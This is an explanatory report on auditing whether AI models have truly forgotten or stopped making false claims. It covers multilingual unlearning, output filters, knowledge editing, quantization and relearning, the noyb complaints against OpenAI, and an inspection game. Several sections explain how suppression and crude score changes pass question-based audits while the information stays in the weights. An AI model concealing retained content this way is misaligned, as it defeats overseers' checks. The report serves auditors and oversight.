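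In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models TOFU facts in one of five languages, then trained the models to unlearn them in the same language or another. A Qwen2.5 model that had learned the facts in Turkish answered 99 percent of the Turkish questions about them correctly, but only 11 percent of the English ones. Unlearning with the English questions, which the model could barely answer, still reduced its Turkish score by 55 percentage points.

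A second experiment suggests why. A model that had learned the facts in English answered only 11 percent of German questions correctly when it replied in German. When researchers asked the same questions in German but requested answers in English, the score rose by 61 percentage points. The model could evidently recall the facts from German questions but had difficulty expressing them in German.

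The model's internal activity is consistent with these results. A language model processes text in a series of layers. When the same question was asked in two languages, the activity was similar in the early and middle layers and diverged in the last ones, where the model prepares its words. Unlearning changed mainly these late layers. That would explain why a repair can affect several languages at once, through the part they share, and still miss some ways of expressing the fact. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar activity doesn't prove that the model is using the same stored fact.

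Lizzo and Heck tested the idea more directly by removing parts of the weights. Removing the part that all languages shared for the forgotten facts made the model pass the forgetting test in every language. Removing only the part specific to one language made it pass in that language, with little change in the others.

Unlearning generally transferred best between languages that share both a script and a family, such as English and German. Unlearning in English transferred better than unlearning in German, perhaps because training data contains far more English. An auditor should therefore ask which languages the company used for its repair, and test most thoroughly in languages distant from those. Testing whether a fact that has stopped appearing can be recovered by other means is a separate task that requires access to the weights.

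### Filters have language gaps too

A filter's coverage depends on how well it handles each language. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, compared two filters that check the user's question to determine whether the model should refuse it. An output filter checks the answer instead, but it can also work poorly in other languages if its developers built it mainly with English examples.

The simpler of the two, a guardrail classifier, runs each question through a language model with one small added layer trained to sort questions into forbidden and allowed. ICCU, the researchers' own system, first groups the forbidden questions by topic and has a language model write a short rule for each group. When a new question arrives, a multilingual program measures how close its meaning is to these groups. If the question is close to one, a language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules applies.

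The table gives the results for 20 forbidden TOFU authors, with questions about the other authors as the ones to allow.

| Version of the questions | Classifier: forbidden questions refused | Classifier: allowed questions refused | ICCU: forbidden questions refused | ICCU: allowed questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0.6% |
| Reworded English | 92.0% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 1.4% |
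| Spanish | 71.7% | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| French | 49.2% | 0.1% | 93.8% | 1.8% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 0.2% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Chinese | 6.7% | 0.6% | 90.7% | 27.7% |

An auditor who tested only in English, even with reworded questions, would have preferred the classifier or seen little difference between it and ICCU. But the classifier was almost useless in Russian and Chinese. ICCU kept working in every language, though in Chinese it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have allowed. China's testing standard permits a model to refuse only 5 percent of harmless questions.

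Even ICCU's good scores would not be enough for Venn on their own. If the unfiltered model calls her a convicted fraudster in 10 percent of its answers and the filter misses 6.2 percent of the French questions, about 0.6 percent of the French answers would still be violations, six times the agreed limit. With the classifier, the rate would be about 5 percent.

A filter that reads only the question may also let through one that doesn't name Venn, such as "Which architects have been in trouble with the law?" An output filter would find her name in the answer. It could also translate each answer into English before checking it, but it would miss the claim whenever the translation lost it.

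If a company combines a filter with unlearning, an auditor shouldn't multiply their separate failure rates to estimate the combined rate, because both may fail in the same languages. If unlearning done in English leaves half of the violations in Chinese, and the filter rarely recognises Chinese questions, the filter adds almost no protection where users need it most. The auditor has to test the finished product in each language.

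### A coverage plan for Clara Venn

The auditor can keep the random sample from the logs and add a separate coverage test to find combinations of language and wording in which the repair fails, even if few people use them.

| What varies | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question language | Widely used languages, the ones the company used for its repair, and a random selection of others | "Clara Venn kimdir?", which is Turkish for "Who is Clara Venn?" |
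| Answer language | The language of the question, and the language in which the claim first appeared | A question in Turkish that requests an answer in English |
| Script | Every script in which many users write the language | Hindi in Devanagari and in Latin letters |
| Phrasing | Plain questions, requests, questions with "can" or "could", and questions with a subordinate clause | "Tell me whether Clara Venn was convicted of fraud." |
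| Directness | Questions that name Venn and questions that don't | "Which architects have been in trouble with the law?" |

With 30 question languages (counting a language twice if people write it in two scripts), two answer languages, four phrasings and two degrees of directness, an auditor has 480 combinations to test. To show that the violation rate is at most 1 percent in each combination, the auditor would need about 300 answers per combination with no violations, or 144,000 in total. Reading them at two minutes each would take 4,800 hours.

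With a budget of 3,000 answers, which take 100 hours to read, the auditor can work in two rounds. The first round covers 120 cells, with 15 different questions in each. The auditor chooses 60 cells for a reason, such as heavy use or distance from the languages of the repair, and draws the other 60 at random from all 480. The chance of seeing at least one violation in a cell's 15 answers is 96 percent if the cell's violation rate is 20 percent, 79 percent if the rate is 10 percent, and only 14 percent if the rate is 1 percent, so this round can reliably find only serious failures.

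If none of the 60 randomly chosen cells shows a violation, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the cells, including those not tested, would have shown one in the same test.

The remaining 1,200 answers go to the four cells with the most violations, 300 for each. These have to be new answers because chance can inflate the first-round rates. Even if every cell had a true rate of 1 percent, about 17 of the 120 would show a violation in the first round, and their apparent rates would be nearly 7 percent or more. If the first round finds no violations, the auditor can use the second to test the four cells where a failure seems most likely. If those answers contain no violations either, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence that all four cells have rates below about 1.5 percent.

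Suppose the second round finds nine violations in 300 answers to Turkish questions, a rate of 3 percent with a plausible range of roughly 1.4 to 5.6 percent. If Turkish makes up 2 percent of the questions about Venn and the rate in all other languages is 0.02 percent, the overall rate is 0.08 percent, which meets the agreed limit of 0.1 percent. The company would therefore pass even though 120 of about 160 violations a month would reach Turkish speakers.

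The auditor should therefore report the worst cell next to the average, with the number of answers each is based on. The average has to come from the log sample, because a plain average over the cells would give a rare combination the same weight as an everyday English question. The parties should also agree beforehand on a limit for the worst cell, perhaps the 1 percent they already chose for questions about a conviction.

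### Checking the translations and the grader

A poor translation can make a chatbot look as if it obeys. Shao and colleagues give the example of a "which city" question that becomes a general "where" in translation, so a country's name would be a correct answer. If a question about Venn's conviction turns into one about her opinion of the trial, an answer that leaves out the conviction doesn't show that the chatbot is obeying the order.

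The researchers gave the translating model both the English question and a description of the fact the question should ask about. The same model then translated each result back into English without seeing the original, and the researchers requested a new translation of any question whose meaning had changed. A second AI model reviewed every question, and people checked 20 random batches of 100 questions that this model had accepted. For cTOFU, bilingual reviewers read 400 examples per language. Lizzo and Heck report in their position paper that between 93 percent (Chinese in Latin letters) and 99 percent (Italian) of these kept the facts intact.

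Translation errors of a few percent do little harm if they are random, because the auditor loses only a few questions. They are much more serious if the translation gets the same word wrong every time. Rare languages need particular care. When Skow and colleagues translated their material back into English, the translation failed for more than half of the question-answer pairs in 19 languages. For widely used languages, the auditor can avoid much of the problem by taking real questions from the logs or asking native speakers to write new ones.

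The grader needs a separate check in every language, because what separates a violation from a harmless answer can vary between languages. The German word "verurteilt" can mean that a criminal court convicted someone or that a civil court ordered them to pay. In Turkish, a verb ending can mark a statement as hearsay, which may turn a plain claim about Venn into a hedged one. The parties have to work with someone who speaks the language to decide how to grade such answers.

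AI graders can be too lenient. Skow and colleagues compared theirs with a human reader on 192 facts, and the AI judged that answers revealed at least part of a fact 11 percentage points less often than the human did. Shao and colleagues left an AI grader out of their main comparison because its strictness might vary between languages, which could look like a difference in forgetting. Xiang and colleagues had native speakers check their automatic grader on 50 examples per language. That is a sensible minimum, but even if all 50 decisions were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be almost 6 percent.

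The plan for Venn already requires the grader to catch all 44 planted violations. Repeating this in ten languages takes 440 planted answers that native speakers have to write or approve. If that is too expensive, the auditor can have people read all the answers in some languages and report the results for the others as less certain.

### Small models and taught facts

None of these studies tests a deployed product. Most of the models are small, downloadable ones with 3 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers ran them without the filters, standing instructions and web search of a commercial chatbot. A larger model may connect languages better, as the improvement in newer models suggests. That could help both repairs and false claims spread from one language to another.

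Another limitation is that most of the experiments use facts about invented people, and the model learned even the real events in Shao and colleagues' benchmark in a short, separate round of training. A fact that appears thousands of times in a model's ordinary training text may be stored differently and be harder to remove. Skow and colleagues also used real news documents in eight languages to test a method for choosing the languages in which to unlearn. Its advantage over an average choice was much smaller than with most of the invented facts. When the prompts came from the start of a document, it left 6 percent less residual access for one model and 3 percent less for another.

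Venn's case may differ from all of these experiments, because the model may have inferred the claim from reports of the trial. It might do so more readily in some languages than in others, depending on its training data in each. The company could then train the model to stop making the claim in English without removing what causes it to make the claim in Turkish.

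## Whether the statement is gone or only held back

A company can stop its chatbot from making a false claim without changing what the model has learned. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI that center on whether this is enough. One is about a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure, and the other is about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT told that he had murdered two of his sons.

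### What OpenAI could block and what it could not correct

The public figure was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, as he confirmed to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birthday for him instead of answering that it didn't have the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because it had no way to correct data. The company could block prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but that would block all information about him.

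The tools OpenAI described could only block everything or nothing, but a filter that checks the model's answers could remove dates of birth and let the rest through. It would also remove the correct date, so it could hide the error without correcting it.

noyb's *Complaint* (2025) documents what ChatGPT answered when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual, asked it who he was. It said that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply.

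ChatGPT later began searching the web when people asked about a person, and it stopped telling the story about Holmen. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges this but argues that the false data may still be in the model. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to rectification. noyb holds that these rules cover data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to others, so blocking the statement would reduce the harm without ending the breach.

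noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false answer and fine-tune the model, which means training it further, until its answers about Holmen are accurate. This remedy is weaker than noyb's own argument. The group also writes that Holmen cannot be absolutely sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. Fine-tuning may only suppress it, so OpenAI could obey the order noyb requested and still hold the data noyb objects to.

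It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to delete. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes OpenAI's reply to a different person, who had complained in the Netherlands. OpenAI explained that its training data isn't indexed by person. The company can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this doesn't find every passage about someone. It found no trace of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs.

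A search for Holmen's name might turn up only true and harmless texts. The model may have invented the murders from patterns in crime reports, and it might produce a similar story about any little-known man from Trondheim. An auditor could check this by asking the same question about made-up Norwegian names. If the story came up much more often for Holmen, the weights would probably contain something specific to him. If it came up equally often for every name, there would be no stored claim about him to erase, although the answers would still be false.

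Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision. In late November 2026, noyb listed Holmen's as pending, with no new entry since June 2025, by which time the Irish authority had taken the lead. The complaint about the birth date also went to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending in December 2025. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads such cases. Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that OpenAI's new Irish company may therefore have stalled proceedings elsewhere.

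### How a company edits one fact

Knowledge editing comes closest to the correction Schrems asked for. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes a fact as an entity, a relation and an attribute, such as "Chrome", "was developed by" and "Google". An edit replaces the attribute, for example changing "Google" to "Apple".

Many editing methods treat a matrix inside the model as a lookup table. When the model reads the last token of "Chrome", one of its layers produces a list of numbers k, called the key. The matrix W turns the key into another list v, the value, which carries information about the developer. The method calculates a new value v* that makes "Apple" the likely answer, and then a change Δ to the matrix that leads from the old key to the new value:

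(W + Δ) · k ≈ v*

For Clara Venn, the company would keep the key for her name and replace the value that leads to "convicted" with one that leads to "a witness". The keys for different names overlap, so changing what the model says about Venn can also change what it says about other people. Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, reduces this by removing the part of the key that many names share.

The standard tests check whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question and to rewordings of it, and whether it answers other questions as before. The table shows the results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights after 1,000 edits.

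| Method | New answer to the edited question | New answer to rewordings | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76% | 74% | 28% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 89% | 31% |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 90% | 74% |

An auditor who asked only the edited questions would consider AlphaEdit nearly perfect, although it had disturbed more than two-thirds of the other facts tested. One edit for Venn would do far less damage than 1,000 edits, but a company that received thousands of similar orders would have to edit the same model thousands of times. After 5,000 edits, even SUIT left only 20 percent of the other facts unchanged, and 58 percent of the rewordings produced the new answer.

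These scores rely on greedy decoding. An older, more lenient convention counts an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. By that measure, SUIT succeeded on 89 percent of the rewordings after 5,000 edits. Suppose an edit raises "a witness" to a probability of 0.5 and leaves "convicted" at 0.3. That edit passes both tests, but the chatbot would still call Venn a convict in three out of ten sampled answers.

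Earlier text in a conversation can also weaken an edit. When Park and colleagues put a sentence before the question, SUIT gave the new answer 96 percent of the time if the sentence was about the edited subject and 92 percent of the time if it was about the old answer. Someone who has just discussed convicted architects may therefore be slightly more likely to get the old claim about Venn.

### What follows from an edited fact

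If Venn was only a witness, she never served a sentence, and no conviction can bar her from public contracts. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether an edit carries over to such consequences and leaves independent facts unchanged. Park and colleagues used it on 100 separate edits. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits to the same model in sequence and compared SUIT with their own method, JNO. The table gives their results for Llama 3.

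| Test | Example for Venn | SUIT, 100 separate edits | SUIT, 839 edits in sequence | JNO, 839 edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | "What was C. M. Venn's role in the trial?" | 100% | 69% | 73% |
| Logically linked facts | "Who was convicted in the trial?" | 26% | 62% | 72% |
| Two steps, starting from the subject | "Does Clara Venn's record bar her from public contracts?" | 50% | Not separate | Not separate |
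| Two steps, leading to the subject | "Was the architect of the Harbour Library convicted?" | 0% | Not separate | Not separate |
| Inference, as one score | Questions like the previous two | Not given | 48% | 58% |
| Other facts about the subject | "Which buildings did Clara Venn design?" | 50% | 58% | 72% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues also gave every method related facts to edit along with each main fact, which may explain why the logically linked facts scored better. JNO also skipped about 4 percent of the edits because it predicted that they would go wrong, and the scores include those edits. Still, SUIT's perfect score for other names fell to 69 percent under the second set of conditions, so a company that reports such a score should also report how many edits the model had received.

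The zero matters most for Venn. Suppose she designed the Harbour Library, and a user asks whether its architect was ever convicted of a crime. The unedited model can reach the false claim in two steps:

1. The architect of the Harbour Library is Clara Venn.
2. Clara Venn was convicted of fraud.

The company has edited the second step, so the chatbot correctly answers "Was Clara Venn convicted of fraud?" But the question about the library doesn't contain her name. The model has to work out the name internally, and it may do so only after the edited layers. In Llama 3, SUIT changes the fifth to ninth of 32 layers. If the name emerges later, the edit has no effect and the model can still draw on the old fact. This probably explains the zero, though Park and colleagues did not test it. AlphaEdit also scored 100 percent for other names and zero on this kind of question.

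If the model identifies Venn as the architect in 80 percent of cases and then makes the claim in 10 percent of those, the violation rate for the question is 8 percent. The rate may be lower if the model first writes "The architect is Clara Venn", because her name is then part of the text and the edit can take effect. The auditor has to count violations separately from the score, because a model can score zero by giving a different wrong answer or no answer, as well as by repeating the old fact.

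### Further training on harmless text

To test whether unlearning has removed a fact, researchers train a copy of the unlearned model on other text and ask about the fact again. If the model answers correctly and the new text didn't contain the answer, the fact was probably still in the weights. Giving a reference model the same training would show how many correct answers are lucky guesses.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three methods to make a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then measured how often the model gave those authors' full names after further training on each of two texts. The first contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same sentence form as the forgotten questions.

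With all three unlearning methods, the text about different authors restored more of the ten authors' names than the text about the ten authors themselves, even though the second text mentioned those names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the known answers less likely, the text about the ten authors restored nothing, while the text about different authors, which had the same sentence form, restored names quickly. A method called SCRUB had suppressed the names fastest, but they all came back.

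Yoon and colleagues found that this happened because the unlearning had mainly made the standard opening, "The full name of the author is", less likely, and had affected the names themselves much less. Further training on the same kind of sentence made the opening likely again, and the name followed. In Venn's case, unlearning might mostly suppress the phrase "was convicted of". If a law firm then trained the model on court reports about other people, the claim about Venn could return by accident.

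The text used in further training doesn't have to make sense. In a test with questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter did. The researchers compared the best scores reached at any point in the further training, which catches short-lived recoveries but can also count a chance peak as a recovery.

Varying the wording during unlearning helped considerably. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the forgotten questions in many forms, so that the model could not pass by avoiding one opening. After 50 steps of unlearning with these questions, none of the names came back. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to know about the other authors, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16, although both scores are low. Training a model to refuse the questions gave less protection than any of the unlearning methods.

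### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to save memory and computing time. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.43120 to 0.43117. Both round to 0.4, so rounding removes the change. If this happens to every weight that unlearning changed, the rounded model is the same as if the unlearning had never happened.

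Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how unlearning BBC news articles changed the weights of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The average change was 0.00003, and 83 percent of the weights did not change at all. Rounding to 4 bits restricts weights to values that were about 0.27 apart in this model, roughly 16 times the largest change to any weight. After rounding, more than 99.9 percent of the weights were therefore the same in the unlearned model as in the original.

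In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), models that had unlearned the BBC articles kept on average about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of them in full precision, and about 54 percent after being rounded to 4 bits. The table shows one of the methods, gradient ascent with an added penalty for changing the model's other answers. The scores measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

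| Version of the model | Word-for-word copying | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, full precision | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Unlearned, then rounded | 34 | 51 | 46 |
| Unlearned with SURE, then rounded | 19 | 35 | 33 |
| Unlearned with Wang and colleagues' method, then rounded | 22 | 33 | 39 |

Rounding also doubled the score for the knowledge the model should have kept. This fits Mishra and Mehreen's explanation, because rounding cancels both the forgetting and the damage that unlearning did.

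A different unlearning method, NPO with no protection for other knowledge, scored zero on all three measures before rounding, so an auditor could have concluded that nothing was left in the model. After rounding, it scored 25 for the knowledge it was meant to forget and 28 for the knowledge it was meant to keep.

SURE, an earlier method, makes larger changes to the parts of the model most closely linked to the forgotten content, so that more of the changes survive rounding. Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding during unlearning and change only a few layers. In the table, both methods reduce the return of forgotten knowledge, but the model still shows more of it than before rounding. Mishra and Mehreen's own method requires the model's raw scores for forgotten answers to differ from the original ones by at least half a rounding step, and they report that the forgetting survives at 4 bits.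 However, many tiny changes to the weights can together produce that difference in scores, so the requirement does not guarantee that any particular change survives.

An auditor who questions the public chatbot tests the weights as the company has rounded them, but one who works with the weights directly has to ask which version the product runs on. The auditor has to test again if the company switches to a more heavily rounded version.

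### Signs inside the model

Checking the weights for the claim would be simpler, and researchers can do this for very small networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise rules such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Each rule leaves a visible pattern in the weights of such a network.

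The researchers then erased one rule in three ways, each time until the network no longer recognised it but still recognised the others. The pattern for the erased rule was almost exactly the same as before after gradient ascent, and nearly unchanged after task-vector erasure, which subtracts the weight changes that come from learning the rule. Further training on the other rules alone brought the erased rule back in 46 percent of the networks treated with gradient ascent and 83 percent of those treated with task vectors. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during erasure, so random drift is an unlikely explanation.

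The exception was distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one, using only examples without the erased rule. The old pattern was gone, and training on the other rules never brought the rule back. Even training on a mixture that included examples of the erased rule didn't restore it within 60 rounds. When the researchers trained only on the erased rule, the network relearned it after a median of 17 rounds, compared with 7 after gradient ascent. Distillation resembles retraining from scratch, which may be why it worked better.

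Nobody can yet read a commercial model's weights this way, but an auditor can compare the model's internal activity before and after a repair. Park and colleagues did this for edited models and found the largest differences at the last token of people's and organisations' names, where the editing methods make their changes. Such a comparison could show that a company has edited something connected with "Venn", but not whether the old claim is still in the model.

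The auditor could also train a probe, a small program that learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model associates a person with a conviction. If the probe still predicts this association for Venn after the repair, the association may still be present. But the probe could also be responding to her real connection with a fraud trial, so the auditor would have to run it on a reference model too, and test it on other people who testified in trials.

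### Why suppression can be detected

A model that has never encountered a claim still gives it some probability. For example, it might say yes in 1 percent of answers when asked whether an unknown architect was convicted of fraud. If a repaired model says yes about Venn only once in a million answers, its training has probably pushed that particular answer down, so the unusually low rate is evidence of the repair.

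In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured this with nine small models, training several versions of each for a total of 45 cases. The models learned two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. The researchers trained a reference model for each case and compared 820 unlearned models with these references.

The researchers call gradient ascent and NPO suppression, because these methods make the known answers unlikely. Restoration methods try to return the model to its earlier state. One trains it to give the same probabilities as before it learned the facts, and another subtracts the weight changes that came from learning them. The researchers measured the distance to the reference model with KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability. At the same level of forgetting, the divergence was about 2 to 4 for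 restoration and 5 to 7 for suppression. The suppressed models gave the forgotten answers much lower probabilities than the reference model did, and were far too certain of the facts they were supposed to keep.

Restoring a model's earlier probabilities doesn't guarantee that the facts are erased, however. The measurement used the same wordings as the training. When Yang and Yeung used new wordings to ask about the facts, even the models that had come close enough to the reference to count as adequate gave the correct answers a probability about 17 times as high as a model that had never learned them. Training the model to give its earlier probabilities often had this weakness too. Subtracting the weight changes carried over better to new wordings but did more damage to the facts the model should have kept.

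An auditor usually has no reference model, so Yang and Yeung developed a screen that doesn't need one. The auditor uses reworded questions to compare the probability the model assigns to the facts it was supposed to forget with the probability it assigns to similar, invented facts it never learned. If the first is clearly higher, the model still contains the facts. In all 45 cases, the screen rejected the model that had not gone through unlearning, and in 44 it accepted the reference model.

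Such a screen needs enough facts for comparison, but Venn's order concerns a single claim. If an auditor compares that claim with equally false claims about 19 other architects, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most probable even if the model knows nothing about Venn. With fewer than 19 comparisons, the auditor could never reach 95 percent confidence that the claim remains, however strong the effect. The screen also needs a version of the model from before it learned the facts, which may not exist if the claim came from the model's original training. On TOFU, the screen rejected every unlearned model, and Yang and Yeung conclude that it cannot be used for such facts.

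Passing the screen is weak evidence of erasure. Only 28 percent of the models that passed were as close to a model retrained without the facts as two such retrained models are to each other. A company can also suppress an answer in a way that the tests miss. When the researchers subtracted 10 from the raw scores of the answers the model was supposed to forget, in 12 of the 45 cases the altered model passed every test based on questioning it.

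Such crude suppression could be enough to satisfy an order about statements. Lowering the score of "convicted" by 10 divides its probability relative to other words by about 22,000. In Venn's example, the probability would fall from 10 percent to about one in 200,000. If the change covered every wording of the claim, the chatbot would easily meet the limit of one violation per 1,000 answers, even though the model would still contain the information.

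### When a filter is enough

A filter alone could satisfy Venn's order. Suppose the company leaves the model's weights unchanged, so that 3.8 percent of all answers about her would contain the claim without a filter. If the company then adds an output filter that misses one violation in 50, the violation rate falls to about 0.08 percent, which is within the agreed limit. The company can improve the filter within hours, and the filter leaves the chatbot's knowledge of Venn's buildings intact.

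Relying on the filter alone is risky. At 200,000 answers a month, a one-day filter failure would let through about 250 violations, or about seven if the company had also reduced the model's own violation rate to 0.1 percent. A careful company therefore has a reason to repair the model even if the order doesn't require it. An auditor should also check what happens when the filter is unavailable. The chatbot could, for example, decline questions about Venn until the filter is working again.

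The filter doesn't help if the company releases the weights, because people who download the model can run it without the filter. They will also round its weights and train it further, and the experiments show that either can bring back content that seemed to be gone. The auditor of a released model should therefore ask the same questions again after typical rounding and after harmless further training. The orders against xAI and Google did not have to address whether the company would be liable for a claim that returns only after a stranger has altered the model.

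Hidden content also matters if the law forbids keeping it. The Munich court that ruled on the GEMA lyrics treated memorised text in the weights as a copy, so filtering the output would not end that infringement. noyb wants a similar result for personal data. The experiments support its factual claim that a model can retain information it no longer outputs, but they don't settle whether that retained information counts as personal data under the GDPR. They also cast doubt on the remedy noyb requested, since fine-tuning often leaves the content recoverable.

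A regulator could use the GDPR's standard of reasonable steps to ask for some measures now and others later. OpenAI could block the false story about Holmen immediately, train the model to unlearn it using varied wordings, and test the model after rounding its weights and training it further. It could then leave the relevant data out of the next model, as it promised the complainant in the Netherlands. The next model could still make up the same story, so the auditor would have to ask it about Holmen before its release.

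## When the company knows it will be tested

Unlearning takes computing time and can make a model worse, so how thoroughly a company does it may depend on how closely it expects anyone to check. A company that knows the test questions can also prepare for those questions alone. An auditor therefore has to plan for a company that reacts to the audit.

### An inspection game

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a game between a company and an auditor. People have asked the company to delete a share η of its training data, and the company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn it, expressed as a number ε. A larger ε allows more traces of the data to remain. At ε = 0, nobody could distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the data. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities of any outcome after unlearning and after retraining may differ by a factor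 of at most about 1.1 (e^0.1), apart from a tiny allowance.

The auditor cannot see ε and chooses a number of inspections m, each at a cost c. If any inspection finds traces, the company pays a fine p and has to unlearn again to a required level ε₀. With the best possible test and no false alarms, one inspection misses the traces with probability e^(−ε), so the chance of catching the company is

Detection = 1 − e^(−m · ε)

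If ε is 0.1, a single inspection finds traces 9.5 percent of the time, and ten inspections find them 63 percent of the time. With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per inspection, an auditor who makes ten inspections spends 10 and collects 12.6 on average. For small ε, the formula is nearly the same as the chance of finding at least one violation in m answers from a chatbot with a violation rate of ε.

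Thorough unlearning lowers the model's quality by G · η²/ε, where G depends on the model, η is the share of data deleted, and a smaller ε means stricter deletion. Halving ε doubles this loss of quality, and doubling η quadruples it. The company weighs the loss against the expected fine. The auditor weighs the expected fines against the cost of inspections, and also benefits from stricter deletion.

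The table shows the solution to the game for the values Lin and colleagues used in their simulations (G = 2,000, c = 1, ε₀ = 0.1 and a fine of 20), leaving out false alarms. Fractional numbers of inspections are averages.

| Data to delete | Number of inspections | Company's ε | Inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Secret | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 2% | Announced | 0.118 | 2.7 | 27% |
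| 5% | Secret | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 20% | Secret | 0.175 | 7.2 | 71% |

When 2 percent of the data must be unlearned, the auditor is left with 2.8 after costs if it announces the number of inspections beforehand, and 1.9 if it keeps the number secret. A secret number can't influence the company's choice, so the auditor keeps adding inspections until the next one would cost more than it brings in. The company expects this and unlearns more thoroughly, which makes traces harder and more expensive to find. By announcing the number first, the auditor can commit to fewer inspections. In the game, announcing never leaves the auditor worse off, because it could always announce the number it would have chosen in secret.

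But the auditor gains partly by accepting less deletion. With secret inspections, the company in the example unlearns more thoroughly than the required level of 0.1, and with announced ones it falls short. Lin and colleagues prove that this weakening occurs only if the auditor puts enough weight on money relative to deletion. An auditor who cares mainly about deletion would announce more inspections than it would carry out in secret, and the company would unlearn more. The announcement also has to be binding, because once the company has settled on 0.118, the auditor would earn most from about 7.3 inspections and so has a reason to break its promise.

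The game also predicts that inspections can fall as deletion requests rise, if the fine is high enough. More requests make thorough unlearning more expensive, so the company does less of it and leaves traces that are easier to find. The auditor can then inspect less and still catch the company more often. In the example the effect is tiny, with inspections falling from 7.4 to 7.2. With a fine of 30, they fall from a peak of 11.0 to 9.8.

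Lin and colleagues see a similar pattern in China, which has high fines and in 2025 required less frequent audits of how companies handle personal data. This is weak support, because they expect many deletion requests there but give no count, and a regulator can reduce audits for many other reasons.

### What the game leaves out

The detection formula assumes that inspections are independent, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same model may produce the same errors. If the ten inspections in the first example always gave the same result, the chance of detection would stay at 9.5 percent instead of rising to 63 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten would count as about 1.8 independent inspections, and the chance would be roughly 17 percent. An auditor therefore gains more from adding a different kind of test than from repeating the first one.

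False alarms matter more for the company. If each inspection wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models, a company that has deleted everything still fails at least one of ten inspections 40 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues report that their main results hold when they allow for false alarms, but the rule that any failure brings a fine would still be unfair. Under the formula, even a company that exactly meets the required level, ε₀ = 0.1, fails at least one of ten inspections 63 percent of the time. The plan for Clara Venn avoids this problem if the parties agree on a tolerated rate and a test that allows a few violations.

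The formula for lost quality comes from a theoretical upper limit on a model's errors, which holds for simple models with a single best solution. Lin and colleagues checked it on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 weights, trained on 1,000 images. They set G high enough for the curve to lie above the measured errors, which followed a similar shape. A language model has billions of weights and doesn't meet the theory's conditions. The formula also makes the loss almost zero when a company has only one claim to remove. But editing a single fact can damage what the model knows about Venn's buildings, and the company still has to pay its engineers to do it.

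Auditors also rarely profit from fines. A court's expert normally earns the same whatever the result. The Dutch order is closer to the game, because xAI would owe any penalties to Offlimits, the foundation that tests Grok.

### Evidence that the company computes itself

Instead of relying on an auditor's inspections, the company could produce evidence of its own. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a way to do this for language models. The company keeps the original model and the unlearned one, and compares the probabilities they give to the same text:

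G = average over the answer's tokens of [ln Pr(token, original) − ln Pr(token, unlearned)]

This G is the gap between two models and is unrelated to the G in the game. Suppose the original model gives each token of "was convicted of fraud" a probability of 0.4 and the unlearned one gives it 0.001. The gap is ln(0.4/0.001) = ln 400, or about 6. For text the model should keep, the gap should be close to zero. The company can show the auditor that the gap is large for the deleted data and small for the rest.

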